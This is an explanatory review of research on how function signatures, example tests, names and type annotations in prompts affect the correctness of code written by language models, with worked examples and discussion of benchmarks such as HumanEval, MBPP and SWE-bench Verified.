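# How function signatures, example tests and other added context affect the correctness of code written by language models

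## What can be added to a coding prompt, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model writes a program by continuing a text supplied by the user, called the prompt. It produces the code piece by piece, drawing each piece from the continuations it computes to be likely. The prompt can be one sentence of plain English, or it can also include the first line of the wanted function, a few worked examples, logical conditions that the result must meet, or files from the project in which the code has to run. Programmers add this material to get correct code more often. It often helps, but some additions have no effect and a few make the code worse.

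The description is the part of the prompt that says in ordinary language what the code should do. A signature is the line that gives a function's name, its parameters and any types the programmer specifies for the parameters and return value. In Python, the language used in most of this research, a docstring is a short text directly under the signature that explains the function. It usually contains the description and often some examples. A test pairs an input with the output that correct code should give. Visible tests appear in the prompt or in files the model can read while it works. The experimenter uses hidden tests, which the model is not shown, to judge the finished code. Execution feedback is the result of running the code, such as an error message or a failed test, which is returned to the model so that it can repair its program. Showing a model a test does not involve running the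 code, so the code may still fail that test.

### One task, built up in layers

*Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) found that adding a signature and tests to the prompt made GPT-4's results worse. The study used Dafny, a language whose programs a proof tool can check, and one of its prompts gave the task "find the maximum run of uppercase characters in a string".

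The description alone leaves open what the function should return. In the string "GeMKSForGERksISBESt", the longest run of capitals is "ISBES". A program could return its length, 5, or the text "ISBES". A program written without regard to the word "run" would count all the capitals and return 13. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the programs a model writes for this description return the length, 30% return the run and 10% return the total count, and that the user wants the length.

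Adding the signature, which takes a string and returns an integer, rules out programs that return text. This leaves 70 of every 100 original programs, and 60 of those are correct, so the correct share rises to 86% (60/70). Adding a test in which "GeMKSForGERksISBESt" must return 5 also rules out the counting programs, which return 13.

| Prompt (invented shares) | Length of the run | The run itself | Count of all capitals |
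|---|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| With the signature | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| With the signature and the test | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The measured effect of each addition depends on the order in which they are added. Here the signature adds 26 percentage points (the difference between two percentages) and the test adds another 14. If the test had come first, it would have ruled out both wrong readings, because 5 is neither "ISBES" nor 13. The test would then have added all 40 points and the signature none. So when an experiment finds no benefit from signatures, the reason may be that the prompt already contained the same information in another form. The effect also depends on which test is chosen. For the input "ABCd", the length of the run and the count of capitals are both 3, so this test alone gives a model no reason to prefer one reading over the other.

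The arithmetic assumes that a model discards every program that conflicts with the prompt and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Real models may do neither. A name like maxRunUppercase may itself shift the model towards runs and away from counting, and a long prompt may distract it. The shares also leave out ordinary bugs. For example, a program meant to find the longest run might record a run only when a lowercase letter ends it. That program passes the test above but fails on "PrECIOusMOVemENTSYT", another test from the same prompt, because the longest run is at the end of the string. It returns 4 instead of 6.

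Running the tests does rule out every program that fails them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tried this with Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on a collection of programming problems called APPS. With one program per problem, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems. When they generated 1,000 programs per problem and drew one from those that passed three example tests in the problem text, it solved 22.8%. The prompt was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from running the tests. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Test-Driven Development for Code Generation*, instead used tests in a repair loop, in which a program collected failures and sent them back to the model for up to five rounds. For the faulty uppercase program, that feedback would show that the code returned 4 instead of the expected 6.

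### Interface, behaviour and recall

In the uppercase example, the programs that return "ISBES" select the right part of the string but return it in the wrong form. They lack interface information, meaning the names, argument order, types and output format that a caller or a test needs in order to run the code. The counting programs lack behavioural information, meaning what the code must compute, including in edge cases.

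Working code can fail every test if the prompt leaves out interface information. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make a diagram generator read type annotations. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task never names, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. The case belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of these that its o3 model did not solve reliably. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced particular implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description never mentioned, which is a gap in behavioural information. Such faults are presumably less common in the whole set, since the engineers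 examined only problems that a strong model found difficult. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

Models do not always use the interface information they are given. In *Tests as Prompt*, Cui (2025) gave models two tests and no description, and asked for a small web application that would pass them. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, succeeded on 30.2% of attempts. Many failures among the weaker models had simple causes. A label on the page differed from the text in the test, even though that text was in the prompt, or the code relied on an outdated version of the web framework or on a module that was not installed. Cui then changed single statements in the tests to match the code, and the success rate rose to 88.5%. That figure is a generous estimate of how much of the code worked, because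 Cui made the changes after seeing the code.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, point out that the docstrings in common test collections often leave out which inputs are legal (only positive integers, for instance) or how the function should handle errors. Code that fills these gaps sensibly can still fail the tests.

Added context can also help by cueing the model to recall a solution from its training data, rather than through the information it provides. For example, one SWE-bench Verified task from Django, a web framework, requires a parameter named edit_only that the task description does not specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was perhaps introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2, which is correct. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced wording from another Django task's description and the fix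 itself, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

The same effect could occur with the uppercase task. It comes from a public collection, and Misu and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4's training data included the Python solutions. A string as odd as "GeMKSForGERksISBESt" could prompt the model to recall the solution. Part of any rise in the score after adding the test would then come from recall and would not carry over to unpublished functions. Recall can also mislead the model. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked a Google model for code to find the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits. The model wrote code that picks the largest number in the list, a far more common exercise with nearly the same wording.

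### Counting correct programs: pass@k

Because a model samples its output, the same prompt can yield a correct program once and a wrong one the next time. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the judging tests. Chen and colleagues generate n programs for each task, where n is at least k, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

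Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of selections of k programs in which every program fails. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with tests, and its score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model writes five programs and two pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the plain success rate. For k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Pass@3 is 0.9, and pass@4 is 1 because any four programs must include a correct one. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k directly from the success rate gives a biased estimate. In this example, that method gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 for pass@2 because it treats the five samples as if the same program could be drawn twice.

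The choice of k changes how large an effect looks. In the invented example, the signature raised the share of correct programs from 60% to 86%. With five independent attempts per prompt, the chance of at least one correct program is 99.0% without the signature and 99.99% with it, so the gain shrinks from 26 points to about one. Additions that mostly help a model choose between readings of the prompt it already produces will show an effect at k = 1 that fades at larger k. High values of k also assume that someone can recognise the correct program. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k programs, whereas pass@1 is the relevant measure for someone who accepts the first suggestion in an editor.

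Measured correctness also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. For one of the Codex models, 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred, since varied programs are more likely to include a correct one. A comparison of two prompts needs to use the same temperature for both or tune it separately for each.

### What the common benchmarks already put in the prompt

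Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. The model receives a function's signature and docstring and must write the body, which is then checked with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. According to Austin and colleagues, the docstrings generally include examples of input and output, though in no consistent number or format. A standard HumanEval prompt therefore already contains a description, a signature and usually some visible tests. To measure what tests contribute, researchers have to remove these examples first, as Mathews and Nagappan did for their baseline.

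Austin and colleagues collected the 974 Python tasks in MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) from paid contributors, who wrote a short description, a solution and three tests for each task. The usual prompt includes the description and all three tests, and the model's code is checked against those same tests, so the original MBPP has no hidden tests. The current set-up described on the UK AI Security Institute's *MBPP* page also gives the model the description and the tests. In its sample task, the model must write a function to find the volume of a triangular prism, and the first test is `find_Volume(10,8,6) == 240`.

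A model could not infer the name find_Volume, with its capital V, from that description. If an experimenter removes the tests and changes nothing else, a correct function called prism_volume will fail, and the lower score will look like evidence that tests help models reason. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such mismatches in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*. They gave GPT-4o only the descriptions, generated 25 programs per task and counted a task as solved if any of them passed. They matched the generated function to the one in the tests so that a different name would not cause a failure. GPT-4o solved 62.9% of the tasks. When they also accepted other reasonable interfaces, such as a different argument order, a number in place of a string of digits, or a list of pairs in place of a dictionary, the figure rose to 78.5%. Rewriting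 the descriptions for clarity while keeping the original tests raised it from 62.9% to only 65.9%. With both changes, it reached 88.2%.

Some of the alternatives that Uniyal and colleagues accept differ in behaviour as well as form. For example, they accept a function that filters non-prime numbers out of a list as an answer to a request to "detect" them. Even so, much of the information in MBPP's tests is about the form of the answer. Any study that compares MBPP with and without tests needs to separate the effect of this information from the effect of the rest, for instance by including the full signature in both prompts.

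EvalPlus keeps the HumanEval prompts unchanged and adds more tests. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT propose difficult inputs, used a program to vary them automatically, and compared each generated function's outputs with those of a reference solution. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 by their count (higher than Chen and colleagues' figure because a few tasks have about a hundred random checks) to 764.1, and GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The original tests had missed an error in a ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the sorted elements that two lists share. The program sorted the elements correctly but then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. Eighteen of the original reference solutions were also defective. The EvalPlus team later expanded the tests for 399 MBPP tasks to 35 times the original number. GPT-4's 12-point drop on HumanEval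 came from the change in tests alone and is as large as the effect of many additions to a prompt, so two prompts are comparable only if the same tests are used for both.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses the risk that a model recalls solutions from its training data. It collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date each one appeared, so an experimenter can use only problems published after a model's training data ended. The 2024 paper counts 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems from after November 2023, its cutoff, which suggests that its training data included some of the earlier ones. The prompt contains the contest statement with its example tests, plus starter code for the LeetCode problems, and the answer is checked against about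 17 unseen tests per problem. A separate part of the benchmark tests repair by giving the model the error message or a failing test after a wrong answer and letting it try again. Scores from that part do not belong in a comparison of prompts because they measure execution feedback.

### Comparing two prompts on the same tasks

Tasks differ in difficulty far more than prompts usually differ in effect. If one group of tasks gets the bare description and another gets the description with tests, the second group may do better only because its tasks are easier. Running every task under both prompts, with the same model, settings and judging tests, avoids this problem. Each task then has one of four outcomes: the model solves it with both prompts, with neither, only with the fuller prompt (a gain), or only with the bare prompt (a loss).

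Suppose that adding tests to the prompts for HumanEval's 164 tasks produces 20 gains and 6 losses. The score rises by 14 tasks, or 8.5 percentage points. It would rise by the same amount with 14 gains and no losses, or with 50 gains and 36 losses. A programmer would want to know which had happened, because each loss is a task that the model could solve without the added tests, and it is worth finding out why it failed with them. McNemar's test uses the counts of gains and losses to judge whether the change could be due to chance. If the added tests had no real effect, each changed task would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would then occur in about one in a hundred experiments, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 36 in about one in six.

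A net change in the number of solved tasks can hide gains and losses on individual tasks. Austin and colleagues edited some MBPP tasks by hand to remove ambiguities and gave 100 tasks to their models in both versions, counting a task as solved if any of a model's samples passed. Their smallest model in this comparison solved 35 tasks in the original version and 45 in the edited version, gaining 13 and losing 3. Five of those 16 tasks had the same text and tests in both versions, so their results changed only by chance. Running an unchanged prompt twice is an easy way to estimate how many such changes to expect.

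Some experimental designs cannot detect when added context makes a model fail a task it would otherwise have solved. Mathews and Nagappan first gave GPT-4 Turbo each problem without tests, then reran only the failures with tests included. This saves money, but a problem solved without tests still counts as solved, even if adding tests would have made the model fail it. Even an irrelevant change to a prompt will turn some borderline failures into successes and some borderline successes into failures, and this procedure counts only the new successes. When Mathews and Nagappan later varied the number of tests over a fixed set of problems, the model did fail some that it had previously solved.

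## Does a function signature make generated code more correct?

When GPT-4o writes functions from real Python projects, adding a signature to the description makes its code correct more often, by at most about ten percentage points. Much of that gain seems to come from the code accepting the right arguments rather than computing better results. The most direct evidence comes from *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024), which tested the signature alongside four other common additions to the prompt.

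### Thirty-two versions of each prompt

Khojah and colleagues started from CoderEval, a collection of 230 functions from 43 Python projects, each with a human-written version and tests. They dropped nine functions whose human-written version failed its own tests, which left 221. These functions are more involved than textbook exercises such as sorting a list. They average 32 lines, and 144 of them depend on other code in the same class, file or project. For the baseline, the researchers edited each description by hand, deleting anything that did not state the function's purpose, such as an example.

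To this they could add any of five elements:

- the signature
- two input-output examples in plain English, one for a typical case and one for an edge case
- an instruction to think carefully and explain the answer step by step
- a persona, which asks the model to answer as a developer who writes simple and clean code
- a list of the packages the code has access to

One function has the description "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format" and the signature `def hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)`. The description does not mention time zones, but the signature shows that the function takes an optional second argument named `tz`.

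Each of the five elements is either present or absent, so every task has 2⁵ = 32 prompts, for a total of 7,072. Sixteen of the 32 contain the signature, and the other sixteen are the same prompts without it. This design shows the effect of a signature in many different prompts, and whether one element strengthens or cancels another. Khojah and colleagues ran every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2 on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 70B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small.

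Across all 32 prompt versions, GPT-4o solved 52.2% of the tasks, Llama 3 50.5% and Mistral 46.9%. GPT-4o did best with the signature and the input-output examples, at 57.5% pass@1, and worst with the step-by-step instruction alone, at 47.1%. The gap between these scores is 10.4 points, so adding only the signature to the bare description gained at most that much, or about 23 of the 221 tasks. Adding both the examples and the step-by-step instruction to the signature gained another 0.1 points, or about one of the 663 programs GPT-4o wrote for each version. A prompt with all five elements did worse than one with only the signature and the examples.

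The researchers also fitted a regression, which estimates how much each element and combination of elements changes the score. The signature significantly improved the scores of all three models. The examples significantly improved the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3, but not Mistral. The step-by-step instruction, the persona and the package list had no significant effect on any model. Combining the signature with the examples added no benefit beyond their separate effects. Khojah and colleagues think this is because an example also shows how many arguments the function takes and what it returns.

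The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had lower pass rates but responded to the additions in similar ways. All of these models are much weaker than current ones. A stronger model may be better at guessing a conventional interface, but no model can work out an arbitrary argument order from a description that omits it.

### What the failures reveal

Python stops a faulty program at the first error and reports its type. A TypeError often means a caller passed two arguments to a function that accepts one. An ImportError means the code imports something that does not exist. An AssertionError means the function ran to the end but returned a value that fails the test.

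When the prompt included a signature, a larger share of GPT-4o's and Llama 3's failures were assertion errors, where the code ran but behaved incorrectly, and a smaller share were type and import errors. Mistral's errors followed no clear pattern. The type errors arose mainly because the model got the number or order of the arguments wrong. Khojah and colleagues also read 40 failed functions for tasks that the model had solved with a different prompt. In some cases, the model did not treat the function as part of a class and so left out `self`, the parameter through which Python passes the object that the function works on.

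In the time-conversion task, for example, a model given only the description could easily write a function whose only parameter is nanoseconds. Even if the conversion were correct, any test that also passes a time zone would raise a TypeError.

Khojah and colleagues gave each generated function the expected name before testing it, so mismatched function names do not explain the gain. Differences in the number or order of arguments could still make a function fail, and parameter names mattered when a test passed an argument by name.

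The shift in error types does not by itself show how much of the gain comes from interface information. Suppose that 100 programs fail, 60 by crashing and 40 by returning a wrong value. If a signature turns 20 of the crashes into correct programs, wrong values rise from 40% to 50% of the failures, although their number is unchanged. A crash can also hide a second fault, so correcting the arguments may only change the error from a crash to a wrong value. This probably happened often. Over all prompts, 29.0% of GPT-4o's programs stopped with a run-time error, and 18.4% ran but gave a wrong result. If every crash had been a simple argument mismatch, the signature could have raised the score by far more than ten points.

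Interface information probably still accounts for most of the gain. The signature mainly reduces interface errors, and the examples, which also reveal the interface, add almost nothing once the signature is there. However, information about the interface is hard to separate completely from information about what the function should do. For example, the parameter `tz=None` specifies how to call the function, but it is also the only hint that the function should handle time zones.

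A cleaner test would accept any reasonable argument order when judging code written without a signature. When Uniyal and colleagues did something similar for MBPP, GPT-4o's score rose by more than the gap between the best and worst prompts in the Khojah experiment, though they allowed 25 attempts per task.

This kind of gain may not matter much to a programmer who is checking the code. Khojah and colleagues note that a person can often fix a missing argument faster than they can write a new prompt. The gain matters more when other software calls the generated function without anyone checking it first.

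Some interface information did not help. The package list names modules but does not show what they contain. In five failures the researchers examined, GPT-4o had tried to import nonexistent functions from packages that were local to the project or unfamiliar to the model. An early version of the prompt also led to code that used the wrong packages, because it stated that the function "uses" the listed ones. Changing this to "has access to (but does not necessarily use)" reduced the problem.

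Interface information should matter most where a model is unlikely to guess it. *NPUEval* (2025) tests code for neural processing units, chips designed for the calculations in neural networks, where a function has to read and write blocks of data of set sizes. When GPT-4.1 wrote the code, leaving out the input and output sizes hurt the results most. Adding examples increased the number of tests passed when the prompt included the sizes, but reduced it when the prompt otherwise had only a description.

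### Correct code with more flaws in style

The signature and the examples improved correctness the most, but they were also associated with more complex code and more code smells. A code smell is a pattern that makes a program harder to maintain, even though the program still works. Khojah and colleagues looked for smells with Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and measured complexity partly by counting the branches in each function. They analyzed only programs that passed their tests.

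"More complex" here means more complex than the code from other prompts. No prompt led to code more complex than the human-written version. Given only the description, all three models wrote functions with slightly fewer branches than the human ones. With the signature added, Llama 3 and Mistral still did so, but GPT-4o's functions no longer differed significantly from the human versions.

Part of the difference in code smells may arise because a model solves different tasks with each prompt. If a signature lets the model solve harder tasks, the comparison includes its longer solutions to those tasks but excludes the failed attempts made without a signature. Khojah and colleagues accept this but consider the differences too large for it to be the whole explanation. Comparing only the tasks that a model solved with both prompts would show whether they are right.

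Many of the smells are minor. The most common ones include overlong lines, unused arguments and missing docstrings. Of the functions written from examples alone, 71% had no docstring. A signature could directly cause unused arguments, because the model has to keep every parameter even if its code doesn't need it.

Signatures also made function bodies more similar to the human originals. Some of this is expected, because a fixed interface leaves fewer ways to write a function. But the tasks come from public projects, and a distinctive signature could lead a model to reproduce the original code. Khojah and colleagues checked for copying and found that 85% of the generated functions had a maximum similarity below 0.4, where 1 is identical text, and none exceeded 0.7. This makes long verbatim copying unlikely, although the measure can miss code with the same structure but different wording.

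### What the function's name contributes

Khojah and colleagues added the whole signature at once, so their results do not separate the effects of the name, the parameters and the types. *How Important are Good Method Names in Neural Code Generation?* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) changed only the name, replacing the function names in HumanEval with "foo" and leaving the descriptions as they were. On one task, changing greatest_common_divisor to foo made all three models in the study write incorrect code, even though the description still explained what to compute.

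The effect over all 164 tasks was smaller. The paper reports how many tasks each model solved and what share of its correct answers it lost, and the number of gains can be calculated from these figures.

| Model | Solved with the original name | Solved with "foo" | Tasks lost | Tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 31 | 26 | 9 | 4 |
| CodeGen | 35 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| CodeT5+ | 36 | 34 | 9 | 7 |

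None of these results alone is strong evidence by McNemar's test. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 in about one experiment in four, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 in about one in seven. For CodeT5+, the gains and losses nearly balance.

Yang and colleagues then used their program, RADAR, to search for more damaging names that still looked natural and resembled the original. RADAR used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidates and keeps the most effective. With the names it found, the three models solved only 21, 20 and 20 tasks. Yang and colleagues report this as a fall of 32% to 44%, but that is relative to scores that were already low, and the fall is 6 to 10 percentage points. It is also a worst case, because the search can try many names for each task to find a harmful one, which a programmer who picks a mediocre name does not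 do.

A second part of RADAR wrote a new function name from the description alone. With these names, the models solved 30, 36 and 33 tasks, close to their original results. The new names add little to the description, so the original names cannot have supplied much missing information. A name probably works as a cue that steers the model towards familiar code if it is good and towards something else if it is bad.

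The study also compared prompts with and without a signature, but only on data for which it had no tests. On Java functions, adding the signature raised the score of the model CodeT5 from 30.4 to 46.1 on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference solution. This is poor evidence that the code was more correct, because the parameter names in a signature usually reappear in the reference solution, and a model that reuses them will score higher even if its code does not work. Yang and colleagues did not run the models without a signature on HumanEval, where tests were available.

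These models solved only about a fifth of HumanEval, far less than GPT-4, so the results are mainly of historical interest. *What Builds Effective In-Context Examples for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence about the names inside example code. The researchers gave four models 362 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench. Each prompt repeated the problem's text with a correct solution below it, but introduced the pair as another question that uses a similar algorithm. The researchers then changed the names in the solution without changing what the code did. The table shows pass@1 for Python.

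| Model | No solution shown | Original solution | Functions renamed | Variables renamed | Misleading variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 61.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.4% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.2% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 30.9% | 63.5% | 55.5% | 41.4% | 37.3% |

"Renamed" here means that the names became neutral labels such as function0 or var0. Variables include the function's parameters. The misleading names were common names from other code, unrelated to their role in the solution. Neutral variable names reduced correctness more than neutral function names did for all four models, in both Java and Python. Misleading names reduced it more than neutral ones in seven of the eight combinations of model and language.

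The result applies only indirectly to signatures, because Li and colleagues measured how well a model uses a solution already in its prompt, not how well it writes one from a description. The prompt also kept the real function name in the starter code that the model had to complete, which may be one reason renaming functions in the example hurt performance so little. But parameter names are also part of a signature, and the experiment gives some reason to think they should be chosen as carefully as the function's name.

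### Parameters and types

Perl allows a more direct test of the parameters. Perl functions usually receive their arguments as a single list, with no named parameters in the first line. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translates HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages, therefore adds lines to the Perl prompts that take each argument from the list and name it. Without these lines, the pass@1 of Codex fell by 8%, although the description and examples remained. The lines give the number, order and names of the arguments, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

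Types had less effect. Removing all type annotations from the Python prompts made no significant difference to Codex's performance. In TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, replacing every type in the signature with "Any" (which accepts all values) lowered pass@1 by 2.5%. Codex also did no better overall in languages with type annotations than in languages without them.

The researchers conclude that types do not generally help a model find the right program. They suggest that precise types help in TypeScript because good TypeScript code normally has them, so a prompt full of "Any" looks unlike the better code in the training data. To check whether TypeScript's type checker was rejecting code that would have worked, they also ran the programs without type checking, and the pass rate did not change significantly.

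These results come from one model from 2022, and the prompts in which the researchers changed the types also contained examples. If a docstring shows that the input [1, 2] should give 3, a type annotation saying that the function takes a list of integers and returns an integer adds almost nothing. Types should matter more when the description is vague and there are no examples, as in the task about runs of capital letters, where the return type distinguished programs that return 5 from those that return "ISBES". The experiments that changed the types did not test such prompts. The comparison between languages included MBPP prompts without examples, but languages differ in much more than their types.

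### Two versions of BigCodeBench

BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks that call on many software libraries, can't show whether a signature helps, because both of its prompts for each task contain one. Models usually do better with the Complete prompt, which has a function header and a detailed docstring, than with the Instruct prompt, which is shorter and written as an ordinary request.

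Inspect Evals' *BigCodeBench* page shows one task in both forms. The function has to generate random ages for the employees of a department and return their mean, median and mode. Both prompts include the same imports, the same age range and the same header, `def task_func(dict1):`. Only the Complete prompt explains that `dict1` maps each department's code to its number of employees. A model given the Instruct prompt has to guess this, and the names `task_func` and `dict1` are little help. The Complete prompt also lists the required packages, which repeats the imports, and gives an example call with its output. It is laid out as unfinished code, while the Instruct prompt is mostly prose.

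*Conv-to-Bench* (2026) lists leaderboard scores for both versions. On the full benchmark, six older open models scored between 3 and 8 points lower with Instruct. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, for example, fell from 48.8% to 40.4%, and CodeLlama 13B from 31.7% to 28.5%. The results were less consistent on a subset of hard tasks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 33.8% to 23.6%, but CodeQwen1.5 7B rose from 15.5% to 18.9%, and CodeLlama 13B also did better with Instruct.

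Newer models also benefit from the extra detail. In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) restored the package requirements and the example to the Instruct prompts and kept the header unchanged. Four open models each wrote ten programs per task. The share of correct programs rose from 46.9% to 59.1% for Qwen3-Coder, from 45.2% to 57.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from 43.4% to 54.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and from 36.2% to 46.1% for Olmo 3.1 32B.

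The restored details may not explain all of the gain. Klassert also changed the surrounding instructions, which now described the model as an expert programmer and asked for code that "passes all tests". Olmo failed to produce any program in 546 cases with the old prompt but in only 279 with the new one, which could account for up to about two of the ten points it gained. In the thesis's sample task, the restored example shows only that the result is a decimal number, which the shorter prompt already stated. The header was the same throughout, so any gain that does come from the restored details comes from information that the signature left out.

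## Do example tests in the prompt make generated code more correct?

In 2021, Austin and colleagues varied the number of tests in their MBPP prompts and found that adding the first test helped far more than adding a second or third. With no tests, their largest model solved 43.2% of 500 problems. It solved 55.2% with one test, 59.0% with two and 58.4% with three. Each test was a Python assertion, such as `assert check(70) == False`, which raises an error if the function returns anything else. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 80 generated programs passed all three of its tests, whether or not the prompt had shown them.

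The 12-point gain from the first test could come from showing the model which arguments the function takes. It does not come from fixing mismatched names, because the prompt without tests still gave the function's name. One MBPP task asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array, and its tests call the function with the array and two further numbers. Other tasks pass a list and its length separately. A model is unlikely to guess these arguments from the description, but a single test reveals them and further tests add little. Austin and colleagues concluded that the model mostly did not use the tests to work out what the code should do. They wrote that the model solved only three more problems with three tests than with one, although their percentages imply 16.

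The tests used to judge the programs could also appear in the prompt, so the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 of the problems to check whether the programs worked on other inputs. The model had solved 33 of these problems by the original tests but only 29 by both sets, so roughly 12% of the apparent solutions failed the harder tests. One task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The model's programs removed every occurrence, and they passed because no string in the original tests contained the character more than twice. Very occasionally, the model wrote code that handled only the inputs in the tests.

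### Results on hidden tests

Mathews and Nagappan judged the code on tests that the model had not seen. They used the EvalPlus versions of MBPP and HumanEval and collected 1,100 problems from the contest site CodeChef, 100 from each of 11 difficulty levels. They submitted the programs for the CodeChef problems to the site's judge.

Mathews and Nagappan gave GPT-4 Turbo the human-written tests only for problems it had failed without them, and the problems it still failed went to the repair loop. They then repeated the MBPP and HumanEval experiments with Llama 3 70B. The table also shows the share of initial failures that the model solved on the attempt with tests, calculated from the published percentages.

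| Model and tasks | Description only | Failures retried with tests | Share of failures rescued | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, MBPP | 69.67% | 82.45% | 42% | 87.71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval | 78.66% | 87.81% | 43% | 93.30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CodeChef | 23.00% | 26.09% | 4% | 30.27% |
| Llama 3, MBPP | 46.37% | 75.94% | 55% | 84.96% |
| Llama 3, HumanEval | 62.20% | 75.61% | 35% | 84.15% |

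The gains in the last column come from execution feedback, so they don't measure the effect of showing tests. Mathews and Nagappan report an improvement of 7.27 percentage points on CodeChef, but 4.18 of those points come from repair and only 3.09 from the tests in the prompt.

Llama 3 gained more than twice as many points as GPT-4 Turbo on MBPP, partly because it had failed more problems at first. On short functions, the retry with tests solved between a third and just over half of the failed problems, but on CodeChef it solved only one in 25. Contest statements usually spell out the input and output formats, so the tests add less information, and the harder part is often finding an algorithm that is both correct and fast enough. The example tests also overstated the CodeChef gain. The second attempt solved 85 more problems when judged by those tests alone, but only 34 more according to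 the site's judge.

### A second attempt for failures only

The model got a second attempt only at problems it had failed, so adding tests could raise the scores but not lower them. The gains may include borderline problems that the model would have solved after any change to the prompt. A temperature of 0 limited random variation between attempts, but the second prompt added both the tests and numbered instructions for using them.

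The hidden tests may have influenced which problems got another attempt. On MBPP, adding tests produced a gain of 12.0 points on the visible tests and 12.78 on the full EvalPlus set. If only programs that failed the visible tests had been retried, the second gain could not be larger, because a program must pass the visible tests to pass the full set. The gap is wider for repair, which gained 2.8 points on the visible tests and 5.26 on the full set. It seems that some programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones also got another attempt, which a programmer with only the visible tests would not have known to request.

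In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4-32k on every problem with and without tests, so any problem it solved only without tests lowers its score with tests. Each prompt contained the function's name and parameters, and the researchers removed the examples from HumanEval's docstrings. The table shows pass@1, with the corresponding figures for the Google model from 2021.

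| Model and tasks | No tests | One test | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google model, MBPP | 10.23% | 15.30% | 16.77% |
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.13% | 78.26% | 80.88% |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.72% | 65.25% | 70.39% |

With all tests in the prompt, GPT-4-32k gained 13.75 points on MBPP and 9.67 on HumanEval, close to GPT-4 Turbo's gains of 12.78 and 9.15 in the retry experiment. But Fakhoury and colleagues judged the programs on the same tests they had shown the model, which inflates the gain, as the retry experiment's design also does. The true effect for GPT-4 is therefore probably somewhat smaller than these figures, though it is unlikely to be zero.

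Even when the prompt included every test used to judge the code and an instruction to pass them, GPT-4-32k wrote a failing program 19% of the time on MBPP and 30% of the time on HumanEval.

### Wrong signatures and misunderstood tasks

Mathews and Nagappan read through the problems that GPT-4 Turbo solved only when the prompt included tests. In three of their MBPP examples, the program written without tests had the right logic but the wrong signature, so the tests supplied missing interface information. With tests, the model also corrected some outputs of the wrong data type. In other cases, it had misunderstood what to compute and had used the wrong formula, matched the wrong text patterns, sorted by the wrong criterion or overlooked an edge case. Mathews and Nagappan give examples of each kind of error but no counts, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from each.

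HumanEval offers a rough way to separate them. Its prompts normally contain the full signature, so wrong signatures cannot explain much of the nine-point gain there. The HumanEval problems in the researchers' list all involve string handling, edge cases or the choice of algorithm. So at least for GPT-4, tests appear to convey some information about how the code should behave.

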